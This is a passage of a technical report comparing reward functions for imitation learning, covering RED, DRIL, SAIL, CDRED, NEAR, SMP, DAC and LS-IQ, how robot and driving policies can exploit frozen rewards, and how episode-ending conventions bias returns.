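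This is an updated reward, and its second part should provide the self-correction that PWIL lacks. The method also rescales each batch's scores so that the median step always earns a reward of 1. Total reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and anyone looking for an exploit has to measure the motion directly.

After 50 million steps, the robot walked at 0.73 metres per second when its episodes began in a demonstrated pose, and at 0.34 when they began in a fixed standing pose far from the demonstrations. From the standing pose, it fell 129 times in 1,024 test episodes, while a version trained without the intermediate points on the paths fell 243 times. All these results come from a single training seed, so chance may account for some of the difference.

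## Frozen models of expert behaviour: random network distillation and related scores

PWIL scores behaviour by a hand-chosen distance. Random Expert Distillation (RED), by Wang and colleagues, instead trains a network on the demonstrations to recognise expert behaviour, then freezes the network and turns its output into a reward. Nothing the policy does can change the score of a state-action pair, so RED comes closest to a truly frozen reward, but it also cannot correct an exploit.

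### How RED builds a reward

RED adapts random network distillation, a technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. RED reverses the incentive and rewards familiar behaviour:

1. Create a target network with random weights that turns a state-action pair into a list of numbers. Never train it.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the demonstrated pairs.
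3. For any other pair, measure the squared difference L(s, a) between the two networks' outputs.
4. Give the policy a reward of exp(−σL) and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor can learn them only where it has examples, so its error should be small near the demonstrations and larger elsewhere. The setting σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, and Wang and colleagues choose it so that most demonstrated pairs receive a reward close to 1. With σ = 50, for example, an error of 0.001 gives a reward of 0.95, an error of 0.01 gives 0.61 and an error of 0.1 gives 0.007.

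If the predictor learned to copy the target everywhere, all behaviour would earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues report that standard training methods do not produce such a predictor.

### Why one random function is not enough

The theory behind RED treats the reward as an estimate of the expert's support. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the reward is 1 for state-action pairs in the support and 0 for all others. A policy that earns 1 at every step must then take the expert's action in every state it visits. With continuous actions, random exploration would almost never find the exact action, so RED uses a graded score that also rewards actions close to the expert's.

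To test whether a pair is in the support, the theory represents each pair as a long list of features. With suitable features, a pair is in the support exactly when some weighted combination of the features of supported pairs reproduces its own features or comes arbitrarily close. Any other pair has a leftover part that no combination can reproduce. The length of this leftover part is zero on the support and positive everywhere else, so it is an ideal score.

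RED estimates this length indirectly. Each output of the target network acts as a random function of the features, and the best predictor trained on the demonstrations matches that function except on the leftover part. Suppose an undemonstrated pair has the leftover part (3, 4). If the random function has weights (4, −3), the prediction error is 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, and the pair looks like expert behaviour. A second function with weights (1, 2) gives an error of 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which distinguishes the pair from expert behaviour. Averaged over many functions with independent weights of variance 1, the squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, the squared length of the leftover part.

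Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because it is not clear how to draw random networks that cover every direction equally. In practice, RED uses a single target network with many outputs instead of many separate functions.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra outputs could help. Suppose that, far from the demonstrations, each output's error is a random draw with a standard deviation of 1. One output then has about an 8% chance of an error below 0.1, and ten independent outputs have about a one in 100 billion chance of all having errors that small. But the outputs of one network share most of their weights, so their errors are not independent. Reinforcement learning also searches for high rewards, so it can find exceptions that random sampling would miss.

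### A blind spot that training never corrects

In the earlier robot example, the expert walks at 1.3 metres per second. RED's predictor was not trained on examples at 3 metres per second, so its error there depends on how the two networks extrapolate. If the error happens to be 0.002, running earns 0.90 per step, compared with 0.95 for the expert's walk and 0.61 for a clumsy walk with an error of 0.01. Because running earns much more than a clumsy walk, a policy that discovers it early may never learn to walk.

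One round of retraining almost eliminated GAIL's reward for running, but RED's is still 0.90 when training ends.

RED's reward is capped at 1, which does limit the harm from exploits. The discriminator initially gave running about four times the reward for walking, whereas a policy that exploits an error in RED's reward can't earn much more than one that imitates the expert well. An exploit in RED is therefore more likely to stop a policy from learning the skill than to make it abandon a skill it has already learned.

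### Loitering on demonstrated behaviour

A policy can also exploit RED using only state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because the score, like SQIL's at a very low λ, ignores how often the expert does something. Suppose a demonstrated drive lasts 1,000 steps, five of them spent waiting for a light at a junction. The policy observes the car's position and speed but not the light. Braking while stationary at the junction earns 0.98, because the predictor fits that state-action pair well, while ordinary driving earns 0.95 on average, so the policy can score higher by staying at the junction than by driving on.

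Repeating the expert's whole drive earns a total reward of about 950. If the policy instead reaches the junction after 200 steps and brakes for the remaining 800, it earns 974, and the reward per step does not fall as it waits.

GAIL's optimal discriminator would discourage this waiting. Waiting makes up 0.5% of the expert's behaviour and 80% of the policy's, so its reward is log(1 + 0.005/0.8) = 0.006, compared with 0.69 for behaviour the policy performs as often as the expert. PWIL's capacity limit would also reduce the reward for waiting within a single episode.

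In the ideal case, a perfect support test led to exact imitation because the expert took only one action in each state. If braking left the car in exactly the same state, that expert would have to brake forever too. Loitering becomes possible when the expert's actions vary, when the policy's observations leave out something the expert used, or when the network gives similar states similar scores, as any neural network does to some degree.

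The environment must also allow the policy to stay in one state. A robot can't hold a mid-stride pose, but it may be able to hold the standing pose at the start of a demonstration.

If an expert's actions vary enough, their support could cover every possible state-action pair. With unlimited data, RED's reward would then be the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that behavioural cloning would succeed with that much data anyway.

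### RED's results in 2019

Wang and colleagues began with a toy task in which each state is a random number between −1 and 1, and the expert chooses the action 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. RED recovered the correct reward almost perfectly and learned faster than GAIL. GAIL also reached the expert's policy, but a discriminator with too many parameters gradually overfitted the demonstrations and gave arbitrary rewards in part of the range. The task is a fair test of whether a reward function favours the right action, but it can't reveal loitering because the policy doesn't influence which state comes next.

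They then trained simulated bodies with four complete demonstrations per task. They also tested replacing L with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The table gives average scores.

| Task | GAIL | RED | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,626 | 3,478 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 | 3,072 | 3,381 |
| Walker | 4,878 | 4,481 | 4,098 |
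| Ant | 3,187 | 3,553 | 3,779 |
| Reacher | −32.4 | −10.4 | −10.9 |

RED was also more consistent. On Walker, its scores had a standard deviation of 21, compared with 2,848 for GAIL. Wang and colleagues attribute this consistency to the fixed reward.

On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED and the autoencoder needed a policy pretrained with behavioural cloning, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward gives the policy more incentive to explore. Another possible explanation is that RED's exponential makes the reward nearly zero everywhere far from the demonstrations, which gives an untrained policy little signal about which changes would help.

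The autoencoder's results show that the random target is not essential. However, an autoencoder can fail by learning to copy any input, which leaves no error anywhere. Wang and colleagues prevented this by penalising large weights. They also found that the autoencoder's performance depended more on its random starting weights than RED's did.

RED had its clearest advantage in a driving simulation. A person demonstrated the task once, driving at about 100 kilometres per hour down a straight track with obstacles in randomly chosen lanes. Every method started from a cloned policy, and the score was the distance driven without a collision. RED averaged 4,825 out of a possible 7,485 over five runs, and its best run completed the track. The autoencoder averaged 4,378, cloning 1,033 and GAIL 795.

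GAIL ended up worse than the policy it started from. Wang and colleagues observed that it often forgot how to avoid an obstacle after a discriminator update, an example of how updating the reward can destabilise training. RED gave almost no reward in collisions and near-collisions, which looked unlike anything in the demonstration. It also had a separate penalty for ending an episode badly, so the frozen score may not account for the whole difference between the two methods.

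The study also included generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which has no discriminator but does update its reward. GMMIL compares the average features of the policy's behaviour with those of the expert. It averaged 2,024 on the driving task and sometimes gave positive rewards just before a collision, so removing the discriminator was evidently not enough to make the reward reliable.

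### Sparse demonstrations and signs of standing still

A year later, much the same team tested RED again under harder conditions in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020). They kept only one in every 20 demonstrated steps, which left about 200 state-action pairs for most tasks. Even with the best policy from five training runs, RED's score fell to 1,056 on Hopper, 1,006 on Ant and −0.2 on HalfCheetah. GAIL still scored 3,827 on Hopper and 4,605 on HalfCheetah.

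These three scores are close to what a robot would get for standing still. The standard reward for Hopper and Ant includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, so standing still for a full 1,000-step episode earns about 1,000 points. HalfCheetah's reward has no such bonus, so standing still earns about zero. RED's scores also barely varied between test episodes, with standard deviations of 0.5 on Hopper and 0.7 on HalfCheetah.

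Loitering would produce this pattern, but the study attributes it to the shortage of expert data and does not describe what the robots did. It also doesn't mention the cloned starting policy that RED had needed on HalfCheetah and Ant. Standing still isn't unique to frozen rewards either, since GAIL scored only 1,013 on Ant.

On Humanoid, with 80 demonstrations, RED improved faster than the other methods at first but settled at a score of 6,012, well below the expert's 10,413. Its policy never crashed in 50 test episodes, but it learned an inferior gait. The policy seems to keep to the kinds of behaviour in the demonstrations without matching how often the expert used each one.

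### Disagreement between cloned policies

Disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL), a method from 2020, measures familiarity without a random target. It trains several policies by behavioural cloning on different samples of the demonstrations. These policies choose similar actions in familiar states, but their choices in unfamiliar states depend on how each one extrapolates. DRIL then freezes these policies and trains a new one with reinforcement learning, rewarding actions on which the frozen policies agree and penalising the rest.

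Agreement within DRIL's group can be misleading if all the members make the same mistake. In SQIL's Car Racing test, the cloned policy tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. If every member did this, DRIL would reward the new policy for leaving the road. Training the members on different samples doesn't help when all the samples lack the same information.

Disagreement doesn't measure frequency either, so a policy trained on it alone could loiter at the junction. However, DRIL also trains the policy by cloning. If the expert drives off in about one in five of its steps at the junction, cloning pulls the policy towards the same rate. This restores some of the frequency information that a support score loses.

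### Multiplying the score by a discriminator

Support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL), the method that the 2020 study proposes, combines RED's score with a discriminator:

r = exp(−σL) × D

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so behaviour earns a high reward only if both are high. In the robot example, the untrained discriminator scored running at almost 1. If RED scores running at 0.007, the product is also about 0.007, so running earns almost no reward. In the junction example, RED scores waiting at 0.98, but D falls to 0.006 once the policy spends 80% of its time waiting, so the product is about 0.006.

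Each score therefore compensates for weaknesses in the other. RED's score is low for most behaviour that neither the expert nor the policy has produced, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary. The discriminator lowers the reward for behaviour that the policy overuses, including behaviour that RED wrongly scores highly and the policy has begun to exploit. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would lose this benefit, because a high score could offset a low one. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the sum performed noticeably worse than the product.

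However, SAIL's reward is no longer frozen. Updating the reward during training allows its errors to be corrected but can also make it unstable, although RED's factor limits where an erratic discriminator can attract the policy.

With the same sparse demonstrations, SAIL scored 4,176 on Ant and 10,590 on Humanoid. GAIL scored 1,013 and 8,781 with its usual logarithmic reward, but 3,413 and 10,133 when its reward used D itself, as SAIL's does. Much of the improvement on Ant therefore came from bounding the discriminator's reward, not from RED. RED's factor more clearly improved consistency on Humanoid, where the standard deviation of the scores was 52 for SAIL and 1,859 for GAIL with the bounded reward.

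SAIL also scored 4,632 on HalfCheetah, where RED alone scored −0.2. If RED's score had been close to zero for good running, it would have suppressed SAIL's reward for running. This suggests that RED's frozen score rewarded good running but did not make the policy prefer it to doing nothing.

The 2020 study also tested whether SAIL's policy would stop at a goal. In a version of Lunar Lander where episodes never ended early, the two versions of GAIL averaged 170 and −69, and some of their policies hovered over the landing site. SAIL averaged 257, about the same as the human expert. But all the adversarial methods, including SAIL, switched between landing and partly hovering during training.

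### CDRED also models the policy's behaviour

RED gives an untrained policy almost no reward, so learning can be slow or fail altogether. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, address this with a second predictor. One predictor learns the random targets on the expert's behaviour and the other learns them on the policy's own. With b_E and b_π as the two prediction errors, including a correction for how often each pair occurs, the reward in their experiments is

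R = σ(−0.8b_E + 0.2b_π)

The first term favours behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. The second gives a bonus for behaviour that the policy hasn't tried much, and the bonus shrinks as the policy repeats that behaviour. The table shows the reward for some made-up errors with σ = 1.

| Behaviour | b_E | b_π | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, not yet tried | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrated, practised often | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
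| Undemonstrated, not yet tried | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Undemonstrated, practised often | 1 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| Blind spot, practised often | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 |

CDRED's reward is an updated reward, since it falls as the policy repeats a behaviour. A policy that loiters at the junction gradually loses its bonus there and gains by trying other demonstrated behaviour. This correction is weaker than GAIL's, because GAIL's discriminator can lower the reward for a blind spot to zero. In CDRED, the expert predictor's error is wrongly small in a blind spot, so the reward there falls no lower than it does for expert behaviour that the policy has practised equally often.

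Even the expert term changes during training. CDRED works inside a world model, a set of networks that compress observations into a shorter code and predict how the code will change. The encoder that produces the code trains together with the predictors, on both the expert's and the policy's data. As the encoder changes, so does the input to the expert predictor, which also keeps training. Only the five random target networks in the reward stay frozen.

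Li and colleagues tested CDRED on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 81% to 99% of trials. IQ-MPC, which trains the same kind of world model with an objective based on IQ-Learn's, succeeded in 12% to 79%. On some walking and running tasks, IQ-MPC learned the skill and then lost it during long training, while CDRED kept it. Because both methods use the same kind of world model, this is a reasonably fair comparison of rewards, though it used only three random seeds.

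Removing the policy's predictor slowed learning on simple tasks and lowered final performance on harder ones. Replacing the learned code with raw observations made CDRED fail completely on a task with many input dimensions. These tests suggest that much of CDRED's success comes from the two parts that RED would have kept fixed. However, they didn't include a check for blind spots, and stable performance on the true task doesn't show whether a policy could exploit the reward if it searched harder.

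### How noise gives a signal far from the data

Energy and diffusion models add random noise to the demonstrations to create training examples of unfamiliar behaviour, rather than relying on how a network extrapolates to it. The network learns to recover the original from the noisy copy, and so learns which direction leads back to expert behaviour.

In the robot example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, running at 3 metres per second is 17 standard deviations from the expert's speed and never occurs in the noisy data. With a standard deviation of 1, about one in 22 noisy examples has a speed of 3 metres per second or more. The network's training data then includes evidence that running is too fast, which was missing for both RED's predictor and a newly trained discriminator.

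Heavy noise also hides detail. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a smoothed score based on the log density of the noisy data differs by only 0.005 between speeds of 1.3 and 1.4. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the difference is 0.5. A useful reward therefore needs heavy noise to guide a poor policy and light noise to refine a good one.

NEAR, the method of Diwan and colleagues, trains a network on 50 noise levels before the policy starts to learn. Its output, called the energy, measures how close a movement is to the demonstrations, and higher energy gives the policy a higher reward. (Physics uses the opposite sign.) Policy training starts with the energy for the heaviest noise, moves to lighter noise when the policy's average reward has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if it falls.

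The reward thus responds to the policy even though the network is frozen, but this doesn't correct the reward's errors. NEAR uses the same energy at every noise level and divides it by the standard deviation of the noise. Moving to lighter noise makes the reward steeper without changing which movement scores highest, so any error in what the reward favours persists across levels.

Switching noise levels can also cause instability, which Diwan and colleagues list as a limitation. At light noise levels, a switch often caused a sudden drop in the policy's reward. Compared with using a single noise level, switching made little difference for walking and running, but it reduced the average position error for a one-legged crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94.

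NEAR performed about as well overall as GAIL's descendant Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP). With 74 recordings of walking, both had an average position error of 0.51 metres. With a single recording, NEAR was clearly worse. Its error on a spinning kick was 0.78 metres, compared with 0.58 for AMP. AMP only has to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's, while NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution, which is hard with so little data.

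The walking speeds are more informative about exploitation. The expert walked at 1.31 metres per second, NEAR's policy at 1.25 and AMP's at 1.87. AMP's policy was too fast, as in the example used throughout this report, although Diwan and colleagues do not trace this to a fault in the discriminator. NEAR's policies moved more slowly than the expert on five of the six tasks. The gap was small for walking and running but large for a stiff, mummy-style walk, where NEAR's policies averaged 0.33 metres per second and the expert 0.73. A frozen reward that ignores frequency could cause this, but so could a badly fitted model, and speeds on that task varied widely between runs.

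Diwan and colleagues describe one weakness that resembles loitering. If the recordings contain a movement from one pose to another as often as the reverse movement, both NEAR and AMP tend to get stuck in a local optimum. A policy could rock back and forth between the two poses, and every step would look like expert behaviour.

### Freezing a discriminator and freezing a diffusion model

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, build a similar reward from a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Score-matching motion priors (SMP) train the model on recordings of human movement and then freeze it. To score the policy's last ten frames of movement, SMP follows three steps:

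1. Add a known sample of random noise to the frames.
2. Ask the frozen model to predict the noise.
3. Repeat this at three noise levels, average the squared errors, and set the reward to the exponential of minus a constant times that average.

The model predicts the noise well if the underlying movement resembles its training data. Adding noise to the policy's movement also makes the input more like the noisy examples from training. NEAR doesn't do this, so its network may receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

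Mu and colleagues calculated the reward at three fixed noise levels from the middle of the range. Very heavy noise hides so much of the movement that the reward can favour bland, average behaviour, which a policy could exploit. Light noise detects jitter well but is unreliable for movements far from the data. Using the same three levels for every score also makes the reward less random than drawing a new level each time.

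SMP's reward is not completely fixed either, because SMP divides the error at each noise level by a running average (*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, 2026). If the constant is 1, a movement whose error equals the average earns exp(−1) = 0.37. If the average later halves, the same movement earns exp(−2) = 0.14. This raises the standard as the policy improves, but a movement with a mistakenly low error at every noise level still earns more than one with higher errors.

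The study also gives the most direct evidence that a policy can exploit a frozen reward. Mu and colleagues trained AMP's discriminator alongside a policy, then froze it and used it to train a new policy on the same task. The character had to reach a target while moving in a given style, such as with its arms out like an aeroplane's wings. A separate classifier judged whether the motion matched the style. The table gives averages over 12 styles.

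| Reward for style | Task score | Style accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMP, discriminator updated | 0.874 | 0.962 |
| AMP, discriminator frozen | 0.771 | 0.205 |
| SMP, diffusion model frozen | 0.879 | 0.962 |

With the frozen discriminator, the new policies often reached the target but moved in the wrong style. For the aeroplane style, they scored 0.871 on the task and zero on style. The discriminator became less accurate as the policy trained, which Mu and colleagues interpret as the policy exploiting the discriminator's errors. Unnatural movements kept earning high scores because the discriminator was no longer being updated.

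The frozen discriminator failed because, by the end of its own training, it had learned to separate the expert's movements from those of a policy that was already good. It may no longer recognise the much cruder mistakes that a new policy makes at first. The diffusion model never depended on a particular policy's mistakes, so it avoids this problem. The comparison shows that freezing is far more dangerous for a discriminator than for a model of the expert's behaviour alone, and this difference also matters for language models.

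SMP's average obscures a poor result on one style, skipping. Its accuracy there was only 0.646 and varied widely between runs, although its task score was slightly higher than AMP's. The policy may have found movements that scored well under the frozen reward without skipping, or the model may have learned that style badly. The style classifier can't distinguish between these explanations. It could also count unnatural movements as correct if they resemble the right style more than any other.

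SMP's training set-up also makes some blind spots harder to find. Each episode starts from a pose that the diffusion model generates, so the policy begins close to expert behaviour. Zou and colleagues' humanoid, described earlier, walked much more slowly when its episodes began far from the demonstrations. Testing SMP from arbitrary starting poses would show more clearly how well noise guides a policy that is far from the data. Mu and colleagues trained a character to get up from arbitrary falls, and it succeeded 99.8% of the time, but it also had a separate reward for raising its body.

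Such task rewards can push a policy well outside the recordings. In a dodgeball task, characters trained with a model of running movements learned to jump and dodge, which the recordings did not contain. SMP scored 0.733 on this task, compared with 0.233 for AMP. This departure from the data was useful, but it shows that a policy can learn behaviour with a lower imitation score when another reward makes up for the loss. *ExpertGen* (2026) also combines a frozen diffusion model, which keeps robot actions close to the expert's, with a task reward to improve on them.

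## Rewards that favour ending or prolonging an episode

A policy often controls how long an episode lasts. A walking robot can end one by falling, a car can end one by crashing, and a robot arm can prolong one by putting off finishing its task. The total reward then depends on the number of steps, so a policy can exploit even a reward that ranks every step correctly. Freezing the reward does not prevent this, because the problem comes from the value the learner assigns to the time after the episode ends.

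### Why the sign of the reward matters

When an episode ends, the environment enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Most reinforcement-learning code stops adding up rewards at that point, which is equivalent to giving the absorbing state a reward of zero forever. Kostrikov and colleagues identified this convention as a source of bias in adversarial imitation, because zero is worse than every other reward if the others are all positive and better if they are all negative.

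Suppose a robot arm can finish its task in 10 steps that earn 1 each, or loiter near the goal for 0.5 a step. At γ = 0.99, finishing earns a discounted total of 9.6, while loitering for 100 steps earns 31.7. In this example of survival bias, the policy earns more by not finishing, even though the reward for each loitering step is correctly lower.

Termination bias instead favours ending the episode early. Under the reward log D, a robot that walks exactly like the expert has D = 0.5 and earns −0.69 a step, or about −690 over 1,000 steps. A robot that falls after three clumsy steps with D = 0.1 earns −2.3 a step but only −6.9 in total, so it gets the higher return.

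Adding a constant b to every reward changes the total for an episode of T steps by

b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

If every episode has the same length, b changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. If the policy controls the episode length T, a positive b favours long episodes and a negative b favours short ones. The bias disappears if the absorbing state also receives b at every step, because every return then changes by b/(1 − γ), however long the episode lasts.

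### DAC gives the absorbing state its own reward

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, learns a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming zero:

1. When an episode reaches a true end state, add one more step to the recording, which leads from the absorbing state back to itself.
2. Mark the absorbing state with an extra input set to 1, and set all its other inputs to 0.
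3. Do this for the demonstrations and for the policy's episodes, and train the discriminator on the added steps along with the rest.
4. Let the critic learn the value of the absorbing state from its reward, as it does for any other state.

The demonstrations determine whether the learned reward favours ending an episode. In the robot-arm example, the absorbing state makes up one in 11 steps of the expert's recordings and one in 101 of the loitering policy's. An optimal discriminator's AIRL reward for that state, log(d_E/d_π), is then log 9.2 = 2.2 per step, or a discounted total of about 222 if it continues for ever, so finishing earns far more reward than loitering. If the expert never ends an episode but the policy keeps ending them by falling, the absorbing state appears only in the policy's data and its reward becomes strongly negative.

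The value of the absorbing state can also be calculated directly, since a constant reward r received forever is worth r/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula was much less stable than letting the critic learn the value step by step, probably because the formula multiplies the output of a network that is still training. At γ = 0.99, changing the absorbing state's reward by 0.1 immediately moves the target for the last step by 9.9.

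They tested DAC on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block against another, as quickly as possible. A person had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With 600 demonstrations, a policy trained with the reward −log(1 − D) and no treatment of absorbing states failed completely, while DAC quickly learned the tasks. DAC's published algorithm uses the AIRL reward, which can be negative, so the treatment of absorbing states may not explain the whole difference.

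### How the bias can raise benchmark scores

The same 2018 study trained a policy on Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step and contained no information from the demonstrations. The policy still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so any positive constant reward trains the policy to keep the robot upright, which is worth about 1,000 points by itself.

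In an appendix to the SQIL paper, Reddy and colleagues compared SQIL with two versions of GAIL, one with DAC's correction and one without. Uncorrected GAIL beat SQIL on Breakout, roughly matched it on Space Invaders, and lost to it on Pong. SQIL beat corrected GAIL on all three games.

Their explanation is that Breakout gives the player five lives and Space Invaders three, and the learner received an end-of-episode signal after each lost life. The uncorrected reward, −log(1 − D), was always positive, so it encouraged the policy to avoid losing lives, as these games require. Pong has far fewer endings, so the bias had less effect there.

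The opposite bias, from log D, helped uncorrected GAIL on Lunar Lander, so in both cases the sign of the reward happened to suit the task. Even with the bias, uncorrected GAIL scored only −34 on Car Racing from the usual start, not much better than random driving.

A constant reward is therefore a useful control for any imitation method. If a policy trained on a positive constant scores nearly as well as one trained on the imitation reward, the benchmark mostly measures survival. RED passes this test on Hopper. It scored 3,626 with four demonstrations, while a policy trained on a constant reward scored roughly 1,000, though the two scores come from studies that used different learning algorithms.

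### Survival bias in PWIL, RED and SQIL

The convention that an episode earns no further reward once it ends remains even without a discriminator. The table shows how this convention combines with each method's rewards. The IQ-Learn and LS-IQ entries assume penalties on both datasets and c = 1.

| Method | Reward per step | Value after the end, γ = 0.99 | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWIL | 0 to 5 | 0 | Prolong the episode |
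| RED | 0 to 1 | 0 | Prolong the episode |
| SQIL | 0 to 1 | 0 | Prolong the episode |
| IQ-Learn | −1 to 1 | 0 | End it early if the policy is poor |
| LS-IQ | −1 to 1 | −100 to 100 | Depends on how the expert's episodes end |

PWIL's capacity limit reduces the reward for loitering, but rewards are never negative, so the policy never gains by ending an episode just to avoid further steps. This bias towards longer episodes helps in walking tasks but works against finishing in tasks that end with success.

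RED's score has the same bias, and Wang and colleagues added a terminal penalty for their driving task. Let r̄ be the average reward on the demonstrations. If an episode's last step earns less than σ₃r̄, the policy receives an additional reward of −σ₂r̄, where σ₂ and σ₃ are set by hand. The paper's formula defines r̄ with a stray minus sign, which would prevent the penalty from ever applying. For example, with r̄ = 0.95, σ₂ = 20 and σ₃ = 0.5, a policy that crashes and earns 0.01 on the last step receives an additional reward of −19.

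A crash already forfeited all future reward, worth up to 95 at 0.95 per step. The penalty adds to that loss and applies at the step that caused the crash, where the critic can learn it directly. It also distinguishes a crash from an ending that resembles the demonstration, which the plain reward treats alike. However, the policy still earns nothing after a good ending, so the penalty gives it no reason to finish. Wang and colleagues used it only for driving and report that their other tasks did not need it.

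SQIL can't use DAC's correction, because it has no learned reward to extend to the absorbing state. It sets the value after the end of a demonstration to zero. In a 300-step demonstration that ends with a landing, with a reward of 1 on each step, a discount factor of 0.99 and no entropy bonus, the first state is worth 95, the state ten steps before landing is worth 9.6, and the last step is worth 1. The critic therefore assigns lower values to the expert's states as the landing approaches. If the policy could return to the first state in 100 unrewarded steps, doing so would be worth about 35, more than landing.

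Reddy and colleagues nevertheless report that SQIL seems insensitive to the choice of terminal reward. It did well both on tasks where ending the episode is always bad, such as walking, and on tasks where success requires ending it, such as landing. This is encouraging, but they tested only a terminal reward of zero. Their Lunar Lander result also comes from the best stretch of training, so it wouldn't show whether the policy later learned to delay the landing.

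### LS-IQ's correction to IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn's implied reward can be negative, which can favour ending an episode early. According to Al-Hafez and colleagues, IQ-Learn sets the value of the next state to zero whenever a step ends the episode. With c = 1, the critic's target for the policy's own steps is −1 plus the discounted value of the next state, so the target for a step that ends in a fall is −1. A policy that stays upright but never behaves like the expert receives −1 at every step, for a total of −100, so falling gives a higher return until the policy has learned to walk.

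LS-IQ corrects this by treating the absorbing state as a place where the last reward continues for ever:

V(s_A) = r_A/(1 − γ)

Here s_A is the absorbing state, and r_A is r_max if the episode came from the expert and r_min if it came from the policy. At γ = 0.99, the target for the step where the policy falls becomes −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. Falling is then as bad as behaving wrongly forever, so the policy gains nothing by falling. For an expert's final step, the target rises from 1 to 100, which removes the decline in value near the end of a demonstration.

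The labels also allow some self-correction. If the policy ends episodes in the same way as the expert and equally often, half the critic's samples for that final step have a target of 100 and half have −100, so the average is zero, as it is for any other correctly imitated step. If the policy finishes only a tenth as often as the expert, the average is 82, which encourages it to finish more often. However, training is noisier because the targets for the same final step differ by 200.

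Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction on a toy task. A point starts in one of four squares and must reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode. The expert takes the shortest path and never enters the red area. IQ-Learn's treatment of endings penalised entering the red area too little, so the policy did not reach the goal consistently. With the corrected value, the policy solved the task.

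They also tested the correction on Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode. These runs clipped the critic's targets but left out LS-IQ's fixed target for the expert's steps, which alone would have corrected the expert's endings. The rewards ranged from −2 to 2. With the correction, the policy learned to walk, and the critic assigned −200, the lowest possible value, to steps that led to a fall. Without it, some runs failed, and the critic assigned such steps only −2 to −6. In the failed runs, it valued ordinary steps about as low as falls, or lower, so the policy had little incentive to stay up.

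This is better evidence for the correction than LS-IQ's overall results on Hopper, Walker and Atlas, where the method also differed from IQ-Learn in other ways. Al-Hafez and colleagues chose Humanoid because they considered Walker and Hopper too easy to show the effect. That weakens their suggestion that one IQ-Learn variant scored poorly on Walker and Hopper because it mishandled the ends of episodes.

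The correction can also make an ending too attractive. In the drone study, Kim and colleagues began with r_max = 2, so at γ = 0.99 the end of an expert's flight would be worth 200. If the critic failed to distinguish a flight that ended near an obstacle from one that ended at the goal, it could assign much of that value to dangerous states. With r_max lowered to 0, a good ending is worth 0 and a crash is worth −200, so there is no large positive value to assign to dangerous states by mistake.

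Kim and colleagues also found that computing the value in closed form was more stable than learning it step by step, the opposite of what Kostrikov and colleagues had found. This may be because LS-IQ's end rewards are constant, while DAC's come from a discriminator that keeps changing. The drone's demonstrations were also short segments sampled from longer flights, and many of the segments did not reach an end state, so a critic would have had little data for learning the value of a good ending.

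### Choosing the bias to suit the task

Some recent work sets the incentive by hand instead of trying to remove the bias. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) trains simulated drivers with the AIRL reward, in episodes that end when a driver collides or leaves the road. This reward is negative whenever the discriminator classifies behaviour as the policy's, so a poor driver can increase its total reward by crashing early. An earlier method added 5 to every reward to prevent this.

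A fixed constant discourages crashing only while the discriminator is fairly weak. If D is 0.1 for the policy's steps, the AIRL reward is −2.2 and the adjusted reward is 2.8. If the discriminator improves and D drops to 0.01, the adjusted reward is only 0.4. At 0.001 it is −1.9, which again favours crashing. The 2025 study therefore recalculates the offset after each round of training to keep the policy's average reward at a chosen target. If the target is positive, continuing to drive is still rewarded on average, however accurate the discriminator becomes. This suits driving, where ending early is always bad, but in a task that ends with success the same offset would encourage the policy to delay finishing.

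A robot arm that has to finish a task needs the opposite incentive. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, gave their baseline reinforcement-learning methods a constant reward of −1 per step on most of their simulated tasks, so that every delay had a cost. Their own method starts with a policy trained by behavioural cloning and derives a frozen reward from it:

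r(s, a) = α[log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

where π is the cloned policy, p gives every action the same probability, and α sets the scale. An action that the cloned policy makes eight times as likely as chance earns 2.1 at α = 1. Unlikely actions earn negative rewards, and the network's design brings the reward close to zero in unfamiliar states.

Good behaviour thus earns a positive reward at every step, which encourages the policy to delay success if the value after success is zero. Subtracting a constant would remove that incentive. If the highest possible reward is 2.1, subtracting 2.1 would leave the best actions with 0 and actions in unfamiliar states with about −2.1.

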